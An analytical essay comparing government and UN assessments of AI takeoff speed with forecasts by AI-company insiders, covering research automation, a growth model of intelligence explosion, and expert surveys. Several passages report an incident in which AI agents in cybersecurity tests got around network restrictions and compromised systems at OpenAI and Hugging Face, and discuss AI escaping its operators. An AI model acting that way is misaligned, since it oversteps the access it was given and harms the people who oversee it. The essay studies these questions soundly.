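# Whether official assessments lag or overstate the views of AI insiders on takeoff

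## What counts as an official assessment, an insider and a fast takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. How long it would last is disputed. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, too short for legislatures, regulators and courts to respond in the usual way, while a slow one gives them years or decades to adjust. Governments and international bodies publish official assessments of how quickly AI could advance. Insiders, the people at the companies that build the most capable systems, make public forecasts on the same question. Some critics say the official documents give a fast takeoff too little weight, and others say they give it too much. Both claims are hard to judge without knowing which documents, which people and which kind of error the critics mean.

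### AI that builds AI

Most arguments for a fast takeoff start from AI research automation, in which AI systems do the scientific and engineering work that produces better AI systems. This is already happening on a large scale. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August 2026.

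If the better AI then does the next round of research, the result is a loop in which AI builds better AI. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. The *Technical primer* published in November 2026 by the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, uses the term only for a loop that needs no human intervention. Other writers also use it for a loop that people still steer. An intelligence explosion is an acceleration that comes from the loop and compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

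Suppose a company runs AI researchers on its own chips, and they find a way to run the same model on half the computing power. The company can now run twice as many researchers to look for the next halving, which is harder to find because the easy savings are gone. It arrives sooner than the last one only if the extra labour outweighs the added difficulty. Chan and colleagues express this balance as r = λ/β, where λ measures how much additional research labour adds to progress and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If r is above 1, each doubling of software quality takes less time than the one before. If r is exactly 1, the pace holds steady, and if it is below 1, progress slows.

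Averaging published estimates for three areas of AI research gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With those values, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the previous one, starting at 4.5 months, then 3.4, then 2.6. After about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times faster than today. The calculation starts from full automation and ignores any shortage of computing power or data. For two of the three areas, the 90% interval around r includes values below 1, at which the loop dies out. Tasks that are hard to automate could also slow progress, as could training runs, which can take three months or more no matter how capable the people or programs planning them are.

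Heavy use of AI in AI research does not by itself imply an intelligence explosion, so a government scientist can accept all of Anthropic's figures and still think a takeoff lasting only months is unlikely. An explosion also would not have to bring superhuman ability in every field at once, since systems could surpass people at mathematics or hacking long before they do at everything else.

Much of the evidence in this argument is given as a time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Length here means the time a skilled person needs, not the time the AI spends working. A horizon depends heavily on the success rate and the field. The AI Security Institute estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens (words or fragments of words) per task, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided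 the tasks resemble those in the institute's own narrow test set. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-mandated review of research, gives a 2025 horizon of 2.5 hours for research and software tasks at a 50% success rate, and a much shorter one at 80%. It puts the doubling time at about seven months. Chan and colleagues, writing later in 2026, put it at about three months since 2024, which would bring tasks of several months within reach by mid-2028.

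### Official documents, by who controls the text

An official assessment is a report on AI's capabilities or risks that a government or international body wrote, commissioned or mandated. This definition covers very different kinds of documents, and who decides the final wording depends on the kind.

Governments commission an independent synthesis, but scientists decide what goes into it. One example is the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England and is chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. Nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations comment on a draft, but the writers have full discretion over the content and make no policy recommendations. The report is meant to help policymakers with what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma, in which acting early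 may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI with a similar purpose and a wider membership. Under the United Nations' *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel must give governments one summary report a year that is relevant to policy but not prescriptive. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) represents their broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point in it. The United Nations (2026) says the first comprehensive report will follow in 2027. The Inquirer reported that UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the 40 seats, but the Trump administration objected to the "nontransparent way" in which they made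 the choice.

Government institutes write from their own tests and answer to a government for what they publish. According to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, its staff have tested over 30 leading models since November 2023, and at first they shared the results mainly within government and with the companies. The institute published its first public overview in December 2025. Its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) gives the purpose as cutting through hype and misinformation about what the systems can and cannot do. The American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Such institutes inform governments about what models can do now, especially where national security is at stake. They forecast takeoff at most as a by-product, and the British institute warns that the curves it fits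 to past results are not predictions.

A commissioned report is an analysis that a government pays an outside firm or research group to write. For example, the US State Department paid the company Gladstone AI for a 2024 report on the security risks of advanced AI. The government sets the question, but the report carries the outside authors' names, and the government is free to ignore it.

Ministers make statements to announce a policy or win support for one, and they and their press offices choose the wording. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, warned of a "dangerous tipping point" as AI advances towards systems that could build themselves without human control. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) records that Burnham had just spoken to the AI Security Institute and to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind,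 so insiders' views had fed directly into an official text. In a primer published the same day, the institute called the speed and extent of automation uncertain and said progress could slow down as well as speed up. Either text can be quoted as the British government's view of takeoff.

CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from January 2026, is not an official assessment. It reports on a workshop that CSET, a policy research group at Georgetown University, held with experts. The paper by Chan and colleagues is not official either, although its authors include Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel. He has co-signed an urgent paper on the intelligence explosion with company insiders and presides over two official assessments, so it is risky to treat "officials" and "insiders" as entirely separate groups.

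### Who counts as an insider

An insider is a current or former leader or researcher at a company that builds the most capable AI systems. This definition covers people with quite different knowledge and motives.

Company leaders, such as Amodei or Sam Altman of OpenAI, see unreleased models and the plans for the next ones. They also speak for firms that need investors, customers and friendly governments, and their forecasts help win that support. Research staff work more closely with the systems but often see only one part of the effort, and many have a financial stake in their employer. They do not always repeat the company's position. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI could pose a species-ending risk within ten years at more than 10%. That is a forecast of catastrophe, not of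 takeoff speed, though the two are easily confused.

Former staff can usually speak more freely than current staff, but their knowledge goes out of date. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024, before AI wrote most of the code at any leading company.

Safety researchers outside the companies should not be counted as insiders, though they often are. They belong to the safety community, the network of researchers, funders and organisations whose main concern is severe risk from advanced AI. Many know company staff well, but they work mostly from published evidence. One example is Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, who is a co-author of the paper by Chan and colleagues and a member of the writing group for the *International AI Safety Report*. Some company researchers also belong to the safety community. When a company scientist and an outside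 safety researcher give the same forecast, they may be drawing on separate evidence or expressing a shared outlook.

### What the critics charge

The case that official texts underweight fast takeoff is that insiders see the evidence first. Companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them, as CSET notes, and Chan and colleagues point out that much of the data on research automation exists only inside those companies. If this AI-assisted research began to accelerate, a few hundred people at a handful of firms would notice first. Official writers would learn of it later, from what the companies chose to publish. They would then have to meet an evidence cut-off, the date after which new findings no longer enter a report, and satisfy many reviewers. On this view, caution is also a bias, and a harmful one, because a fast takeoff would leave no time for a corrected edition.

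Critics who say that official texts give too much weight to an intelligence explosion argue that the evidence for one is thin. Nobody has observed one, the estimates of r are compatible with a feedback loop that dies out, and the experts CSET convened did not agree on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or to plateau. Some critics suspect that advisers from the safety community gave such a speculative scenario its prominent place in government reports. Others suspect the companies, which gain from the belief that their product is about to become the most powerful technology in history, because that belief attracts capital and gives their chief executives access to prime ministers. Both groups suspect a form of capture, in which an outside group bends a public body's judgement towards its own interests or outlook.

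"Underweight" is ambiguous. A critic who uses it may mean that a text is out of date, that its authors give the scenario too low a probability, or that they share the insiders' view but word it more softly. Each of these criticisms requires different evidence.

We can tell whether an assessment is out of date by comparing the evidence available when it was written with what came later. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported mixed evidence on research automation: AI agents did better than people at two-hour research engineering tasks but had lower success rates at eight-hour ones. Anthropic didn't publish its 26% figure until that September, so leaving it out was not an error of judgement. More frequent updates would fix the problem.

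Official assessments often give no probability for a fast takeoff, so critics cannot object that the probability is too low. Bengio and colleagues do quote a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of prediction. But that would be a threefold speed-up, far short of a fast takeoff, so these figures do not show how likely the forecasters think a takeoff within months is.

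Soft wording is the hardest of the three to prove. The members of a panel might each privately put the chance of a fast takeoff at 20%, yet all agree to sign only the sentence "experts disagree about this possibility". A reader might take that to mean 2%. The error would come from the drafting, not from old data or the members' judgment, and an outsider could detect it only by learning the members' own estimates. The charge that a text overstates fast takeoff is ambiguous in the same way. The text may rely on old evidence, give too high a probability, or describe a modest probability in alarming words.

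Even a proven gap between official assessments and insiders' views doesn't show which is right. If insiders expect a fast takeoff and none comes, a report that matched their view was wrong, and one that lagged behind it was closer to the truth, though perhaps only by luck. If a fast takeoff does come, a report that predicted an even faster one than insiders did may prove the most accurate. It may take a long time to find out. CSET warns that people who disagree about research automation start from different assumptions about how AI research works, and that new data on its progress may not be enough to resolve their disagreement.

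## How far official texts and insiders' statements differ

Official texts and insiders' statements differ less over how much AI progress could speed up than over when this might happen, how much attention it deserves and what governments should do about it. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* said that decades of progress could happen in years. Seven months later, senior people from OpenAI and Anthropic signed a paper that described a speed-up of about the same size, but they thought the conditions for it might arrive within a few years and wanted heads of government to prepare at once.

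### The official passages

Bengio and colleagues cover future capabilities in section 1.3 of the safety report. They build it around four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that does economic research for its mostly wealthy member countries.

In the OECD's slowest scenario, progress stalls, and AI systems in 2030 quickly do many tasks that take people hours but still invent facts and need detailed prompting and review. If progress slows, they become useful assistants that can operate a computer and correct their own errors but cannot robustly learn new skills. If rapid progress continues, they can do many digital professional tasks that take a person a month. If it accelerates, they match or surpass people at cognitive work and pursue broad goals on their own, but still lag behind people at most physical tasks.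 The OECD compares these scenarios, in order, to passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster around 1960; antibiotic discovery, which slowed once researchers had made the easy finds; computing power on chips, which doubled about every two years for five decades; and DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020.

Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible, report little expert consensus about which is most likely, and assign no probabilities. A minister could reasonably conclude either that a stall and an acceleration are equally likely, or that acceleration is a remote possibility listed for completeness.

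The fastest of the OECD's four scenarios ends in 2030 with AI about as capable as a human remote worker. A takeoff would begin at roughly that point, so even this scenario isn't a fast takeoff. The scenarios describe how capable AI might be by a fixed date, but not how quickly it would improve after that. A government that planned for all four would be ready for a takeoff that started around 2030, but not for one that had already finished by then.

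The possibility of a takeoff comes up elsewhere in section 1.3, in two paragraphs on research automation. Bengio and colleagues write that "decades of progress could happen in years" if each advance that speeds up AI research also helps to bring about the next. They put this passage under the heading "What bottlenecks might slow down progress?", where few readers would look for a warning about acceleration. The closest they come to giving a probability is the pilot study on six years of progress in two. When forecasters assumed that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, the estimate rose to 18%. That is presumably the superforecasters' answer, up from 8%, since the AI forecasters started at 20%. If so, the superforecasters doubted more than AI's ability to do research, because they thought a threefold speed-up improbable even with such systems at work.

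In its preliminary report of July 2026, the United Nations panel divides AI's future development into three undated stages. In the short term, it expects larger models and early agents, systems that act on their own with software tools. In the medium term, it expects AI that reasons about cause and effect, networks of agents, mature tools for inspecting what happens inside a model, and established governance frameworks. It expects "self-organizing and self-improving agents" and an "exponential acceleration of the technology" only in the long term. In this order, people learn to inspect and govern AI before AI improves itself. Chan and colleagues fear the reverse, because legal and institutional safeguards can take years to set up and would come too late if work on them began only after the capabilities arrived.

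Elsewhere, the preliminary report describes AI as already helping to develop AI. The panel notes that AI developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, and that some forecasters expect the resulting feedback to accelerate progress. It also reproduces an index of roughly 40 benchmarks from the research group Epoch AI, on which the best systems have gained 15.3 points a year since April 2024, compared with 8.1 points a year before that. These passages don't strictly contradict the list of stages, because people still direct the AI that writes code today, whereas the self-improving agents listed for the long term would presumably direct themselves. But someone who read only the forecast would think that AI's role in developing AI was still far off.

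The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI returned to the dangers of capable agents on 21 September 2026 with *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief is about an incident that summer in which AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests got around network restrictions and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and the brief is not about takeoff speed. But the panel's language had become much stronger since July. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), it writes that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

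The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), presents past test results, so it can hardly understate or overstate a future takeoff. It can go out of date, however, and its cybersecurity findings soon did. By May 2026, AISI had reported that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete alone was doubling every few months, that the doubling time had shortened, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

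In the primer of 30 November 2026, AI Security Institute staff write that research automation could bring forward capabilities useful for cyber or biological attacks, and could outpace the work of measuring AI systems and making them safe. They add that an AI system could, in principle, come to do most or all of the work of developing its successor.

### What company leaders have said

Company leaders forecast when AI will reach human level more often than how fast it will improve after that. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has since about 2011 put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at roughly 50%. In December 2025 he repeated the figure for "minimal AGI", an artificial general intelligence that can do the cognitive tasks an ordinary person can. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that AI with all human cognitive abilities had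 a 50% chance of arriving by the end of the decade. He also doubted whether AI could close the self-improvement loop without people. Official reports lack probabilities like these, but both figures are for the start of a takeoff, so someone could accept them and still expect the takeoff to last thirty years.

In the June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that "the takeoff has started" and described AI's help with AI research as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". Altman expected the change to be gradual and to feel manageable to people living through it. In October 2025 Altman announced two internal goals for OpenAI: an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman added that the company might completely fail to meet them. A goal is weaker evidence than a forecast, since firms also set goals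 to motivate staff and impress investors.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 and might then compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. This forecast also fits decades of progress into years, but in medicine rather than in AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that AI models might be only one or two years from building the next generation on their own. Leaders often revise such forecasts, so each shows only what its author thought at the time.

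In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, subtitled "Our progress toward recursive self-improvement, and its implications". According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the Anthropic text tracked the productivity gains that the company's software engineers got from AI, and it made "recursive self-improvement" a catchphrase on social media. Higher output from programmers is a sign of research automation, but it is several steps away from a takeoff. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI took a similar line that autumn. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) reported that they considered the training of new models close to self-improvement.

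The September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues is the fullest statement signed by insiders. Its signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Clark also co-wrote *When AI builds itself*, so the two texts are not independent. Only four of the paper's 22 authors list an AI company or Microsoft as an affiliation, and most of the others work at universities and policy institutes. Chan and colleagues write that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, "and possibly all of it". They too give no probability for an intelligence explosion, but they say preliminary evidence suggests one is possible.

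The table puts the main passages next to each other. A dash means that the wording comes without a probability.

| Date | Source | Wording or substance | Time frame | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Official** | | | | |
| December 2025 | AISI | What leading systems can do | Two years of tests | — |
| February 2026 | Bengio and colleagues | Four scenarios, from a stall to an acceleration | 2030 | — |
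| February 2026 | Bengio and colleagues | "decades of progress could happen in years" | Undated | 20% and 8%, for six years' progress in two |
| July 2026 | United Nations | "exponential acceleration of the technology" | "Long-term", undated | — |
| November 2026 | AI Security Institute | Automation could outpace measurement and safety work | Speed "uncertain" | — |
| **Insiders** | | | | |
| June 2025 | Altman | "the takeoff has started" | Present | — |
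| October 2025 | Altman | A true automated AI researcher | March 2028, as a goal | — |
| December 2025 | Legg | Minimal AGI | By 2028 | 50% |
| January 2026 | Hassabis | AI with all human cognitive abilities | By 2030 | 50% |
| January 2026 | Amodei | AI that builds the next generation on its own | One to two years | — |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | "Our progress toward recursive self-improvement" | Gains so far | — |
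| September 2026 | Chan and colleagues | Years of advances "compressed into months or less" | Most AI research automated within a few years | — |

No row has a probability for a takeoff that lasts months. The official figures come from outside forecasters and concern a threefold speed-up, while the insiders' figures concern the arrival of human-level AI. These texts are therefore not enough to show that official bodies think a fast takeoff is less likely than insiders do.

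### A year of progress in five weeks

Chan and colleagues do put a number on the speed-up, on the assumption that AI does all AI research. Let A be the quality of the software and E the amount of research labour. They assume that quality grows as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where λ again stands for the benefit of extra labour and β for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. More efficient software runs more AI researchers on the same chips, so E rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of E makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β). The exponent is positive only when r, or λ/β, is above 1, which is why growth then speeds up as the software improves.

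Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill derived the values from historical data on three areas of AI research. Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. On average λ exceeds β by 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Growth becomes ten times as fast after log₂(10)/0.39 doublings, or about 8.5. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine to get 17 months. At that point, a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

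AI would reach the five-week pace only at the end of the 17 months. Nine doublings at today's pace would take about 40 months, so AI would make a little over three years' progress in those 17 months. The formula then fits all later doublings, infinitely many of them, into less than two more months. Chan and colleagues recognise that this is impossible, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited. The calculation therefore describes the approach to an intelligence explosion much better than the explosion itself.

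The 17-month figure also depends heavily on the inputs. With β held at its average, it rises to about 31 months if r is 1.2 and falls to about 9 if r is 1.9. It also assumes that software efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months. At that pace efficiency improves more than sixfold in a year, slightly above the two- to sixfold range that Bengio and colleagues report. They write that studies suggest a threefold improvement. If progress starts from that slower pace, the first doubling takes 7.6 months and a tenfold acceleration from there takes about 29.

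Besides full automation, Chan and colleagues require that r stay where it is and that no other bottleneck appear. The two 90% intervals for r that reach below 1 are wide, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 0.73 to 2.09. The assumption that the supply of chips stays roughly constant looks the most doubtful, because the data come from years when, according to Bengio and colleagues, the computing power used to train the largest models grew about fivefold annually. Some software advances, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, bring large gains in big training runs but relatively small ones in small runs. Historical estimates may therefore attribute progress to researchers that extra chips made possible, in which case r would be lower without those chips. If useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone could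 not produce an explosion.

Most estimates of r also contain errors in the other direction. They leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, and they treat better AI researchers as equivalent to more of them, though one brilliant scientist might achieve what no number of mediocre ones could. Chan and colleagues don't claim to know which errors are larger, and they ask governments to collect the data needed to find out.

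"Decades of progress in years" is a much looser expression. It could mean a fourfold speed-up (two decades in five years) or a fifteenfold one (three decades in two years), a range that includes the paper's tenfold pace. Twenty years of progress in two years is the same speed as one year of progress in five weeks, so the two describe different events only if the fast period lasts longer in one case than in the other. A takeoff at this speed would leave time for an emergency law, and perhaps for another edition of the safety report, if it lasted two years, but not if it was over in a few months. Neither text makes clear how long the fast period would last.

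The acceleration so far is much smaller. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that the pace of AI research at Anthropic had roughly doubled since October 2025. Anthropic, which had an upcoming stock market listing, did not let METR share much of the underlying data.

### Date, weight and urgency

The sources differ more on dates than on the size of the speed-up. Chan and colleagues extend the recent trend in time horizons and project that AI will complete research projects of several months by mid-2028. In the OECD scenario where rapid progress continues, AI manages month-long tasks in 2030. Bengio and colleagues extend a trend of their own and project only software tasks of several days by 2030, partly because they use the older doubling time of seven months and require an 80% success rate. The trend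 alone cannot establish that full automation will come as early as mid-2028, but if it did, AI progress would be ten times faster by about the end of 2029 on the central estimate, before the final year of the OECD's scenarios.

The difference in weight is harder to interpret. Bengio and colleagues give research automation two paragraphs in a survey that also covers fraud, cyberattacks, biological weapons and jobs, while Chan and colleagues give it a whole paper. A survey always devotes less space to any one danger than a paper about that danger does, so the short treatment is weak evidence of how seriously the survey's writers take it. The OECD scenarios are better evidence because they set out specific futures, and none of them includes a takeoff completed before 2030.

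The texts differ most on what governments should do. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider placing auditors inside AI companies, limiting how far capabilities may rise in a given period, and preparing ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres. They acknowledge that governments could abuse such powers and that delay has costs. In a summary dated 28 September 2026, they say that policymakers, "including heads of government", urgently need to prepare. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations beyond calling contingency planning across several scenarios essential. They warn governments against both underestimating rapid advances and overreacting to advances that may never lead to practical applications, but don't say which mistake is worse. Chan and colleagues think the stakes make underestimation the greater danger.

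### The same people in both texts

Eight of the September paper's 22 signatories also worked on or reviewed the safety report, which is evidence against explaining these differences by saying that officials and insiders listen to different experts. Besides Bengio, five signatories had official roles in the report. Geoffrey Hinton was a senior adviser, Tom Davidson, Sam Manning and Girish Sastry were members of the writing group, and Sören Mindermann was scientific adviser to the chair. Alan Chan and the economist Anton Korinek reviewed the report informally. Ho, whose estimates of r drive the paper's calculation, was also in the report's writing group, although the report's passage on research automation contains no estimate of r. The people who wrote the official text knew the argument for an intelligence explosion well, and some of them had helped to develop it.

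Comparing the two texts through these authors holds their training and general outlook roughly constant, but the texts were published about seven months apart. If time horizons double every three months, the tasks AI could handle became about five times as long in that period. The evidence also changed, since Anthropic had not yet released its figures on automated research when the report came out. The purposes differed too, because Bengio and colleagues were summarising a field for governments that disagree with one another, while Chan and colleagues were trying to persuade governments to act. If Bengio's two texts differ in tone, the comparison cannot show whether he changed his mind, responded to new data or wrote for another purpose.

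The eight people named in both texts are also a small and unusual sample. More than 100 experts contributed to the safety report, and according to its disclaimer, it may not represent the views of the chair or any other individual. People sign a paper like Chan and colleagues' because they agree with it. Others who advised on the report, such as the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, did not sign the paper, perhaps because they disagreed or because nobody asked them. The overlap shows that an official report can be cautious even when several of its contributors are alarmed, but it doesn't show what the typical contributor believed.

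The United Nations panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident is a closer match in time, since it came out a week before the summary of the September paper. Bengio had a leading role in the brief and signed the paper. In the press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI quotes him as saying that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel declines either to predict a severe loss of control or to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable. In the paper, Chan and colleagues use the same incident to illustrate how AI could escape its operators, and they consider consequences as extreme as human extinction. The official brief is about as blunt as the paper on the present danger. But the panel's forty scientists may find it easier to be blunt about a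 past event than about a forecast, so the brief is a poor guide to how they would write about takeoff.

On takeoff itself, the best comparison is with the primer that the AI Security Institute published two months after the paper. Different people wrote the two texts, but the subject is the same. The institute's staff accept that better AI can speed up the research that produces better AI, and that safety work might not keep up. Chan and colleagues believe that the productivity gains from newer systems are probably approaching the level at which an explosion could start, while the institute's staff stress that progress might slow down as well as speed up. Publication delay cannot explain this difference in emphasis, because the primer came out after the paper.

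## Whether insiders are a sound standard of comparison

A gap between official texts and insiders' statements is evidence against the officials only if the insiders are more reliable. Insiders know things that outsiders don't. But AI companies attract people who already expect rapid progress, the companies profit more from some forecasts than others, and journalists choose which remarks reach the public.

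### From private evidence to a public forecast

Company staff work with new models before anyone else. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, give the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI spent six months testing and refining before release. If time horizons double every three months, staff with a six-month lead see systems that can handle tasks four times as long as released systems can. This knowledge leads insiders to predict earlier dates for takeoff, which is justified if the unreleased systems are that much better. But insiders also see failed training runs and disappointing experiments that outsiders seldom hear about, which can lead them to predict later dates.

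Private evidence helps much less in estimating the speed of a takeoff, since no company has been through one. METR (2025) wrote that researchers were getting better at measuring AI's research skills but still disagreed significantly about what the measurements implied.

AI companies probably attract people who already expect fast progress, which skews insiders' forecasts in that direction. Company researchers told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" often leave academia for the leading companies. Someone who expects AI to stall has less reason to make that move, or to accept shares as part of their pay. Participants also said that their colleagues tended to think as they did, so fifty employees with the same forecast may represent far fewer than fifty independent judgements. Neither effect shows that the forecasts are wrong.

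It is harder to tell which way the commercial motive biases insiders' views. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that AI companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year". Raising that money depends on what investors expect, which rewards strong claims about what the products can do. On its page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes efficiency gains in "real knowledge-work tasks", but the figures that follow come from simulations on a computer-use benchmark. Astra took about 40 minutes per task and scored 72.6%, compared with 75 minutes and 65.7% for an earlier model. The figures may be accurate, but a customer could easily mistake them for measurements of office work.

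Investors may like to hear that a product will soon be very powerful, but they have less reason to like the prospect of an intelligence explosion that nobody controls, because it frightens customers and invites regulation. The most profitable story is probably that AI becomes extremely capable quite soon and the world adjusts comfortably, roughly as Sam Altman described in *The Gentle Singularity*. Commercial motives could therefore lead company leaders to expect human-level AI sooner, while making the takeoff that follows sound slower.

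Journalists then choose what to repeat, and early dates make better headlines. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported on expert views under a headline that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year", which gives only the early end of a range and no probability. Some coverage is more sceptical. *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) asks in its standfirst whether readers should believe the people who fear a violent acceleration. Research groups also lose detail when they summarise their own work. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (Good Judgment, 2026) objects to calling superforecasters' views of AI "bullish", and says a Forecasting Research Institute blog post left out nuances in the full survey report. Good Judgment's business is human forecasting, so it has a stake in the matter.

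### Twenty-five interviews

Most public forecasts come from company leaders. Field and colleagues interviewed less prominent researchers and kept them anonymous, which removes much of the incentive to promote an employer. In August and September 2025 they talked to 25 people for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven were research scientists at xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, and four more used to work at leading AI companies. Nine were academics, five of them PhD students. Two worked at other large technology companies, two at nonprofits, and one had founded a startup.

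Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen thought it would make other AI risks worse, and 17 feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. But 16 expressed doubts about explosive growth on technical grounds, such as limited computing power or a lack of good data. So at least 11 people both named research automation as a top risk and expressed doubts about explosive growth.

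Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement of existing systems. Academics more often expected obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough could remove, and they were more sceptical of explosive growth. A former company researcher explained the difference by saying that people inside the companies had watched one argument against rapid progress after another turn out to be false. A professor also called scepticism "a cultural thing in academia", and a PhD student said that anyone there who raised the possibility of an intelligence explosion risked being taken for a crackpot. If so, career concerns may make academics' public statements too cautious, just as company leaders' statements may be too bold, and academics aren't a neutral baseline either.

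We cannot tell from the sample how common any of these views is. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 157 did not take part. Even among those invited, the share who would have named research automation as a top risk could be anything from 11% to 97%, depending on what the 157 thought. They found seven participants through papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion" and eight through conference workshops, including one on self-improving models. The remaining ten came through recommendations and through contacts from the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, which trains AI safety researchers and also funded the study. The interviewers asked for the names of people who might disagree, but a researcher who thought the subject silly was unlikely to turn up in the searches or to give up an hour to discuss it.

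The question behind the 20 out of 25 figure also covered much more than takeoff. Participants compared other AI risks with the risks from systems "able to meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models", a description that today's coding agents arguably meet. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing better AI "faster and better than the last time, resulting in exponential growth". This combines accelerating improvement, which requires an r above 1, with plain exponential growth, which requires an r of exactly 1. The definition gives no duration and the interviewers didn't ask for probabilities, so a participant who expected the loop to last twenty years could have given the same answers as one who expected it to last six months.

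Small differences in the counts deserve little weight because Field alone developed the categories, Claude sorted the transcripts for the charts, and nobody measured how often a second reader would have agreed. Field and colleagues write in their abstract that 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments increasingly to keep advanced research systems for internal use, while in the results they write that half of the 20 who clearly addressed the question expected companies to do so. The interviews are good evidence that some company researchers are privately alarmed, and of their stated reasons, but estimating how many feel that way would require a larger survey.

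### What larger panels add

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the largest regular survey of this kind. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey's panel of 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy, who make forecasts every month alongside superforecasters and members of the public. The panel would be hard to dismiss as the project of one camp, because its designers include Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic of fast takeoff, and its funders include Open Philanthropy, a large supporter of AI safety research.

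In the first three rounds, from June 2025 onwards, the typical expert expected much slower progress than company leaders did, and Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the four professions. The lack of differences seems to be only weak evidence against the divide that Field and colleagues describe, because only 20 of the panel's 76 industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The other 56 largely determine the industry group's median, and most of them presumably have no access to unreleased models. A separate result for staff of the leading developers would be much more useful.

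The panel's best-known result on fast progress depends on an unusual question. Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI does years of research in days or weeks, and 28% to "slow" progress. But the Forecasting Research Institute had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. An expert certain of moderate progress might still answer 23% for the rapid scenario, expecting some colleagues to judge the same world differently. The institute revised its wording after critics pointed this out.

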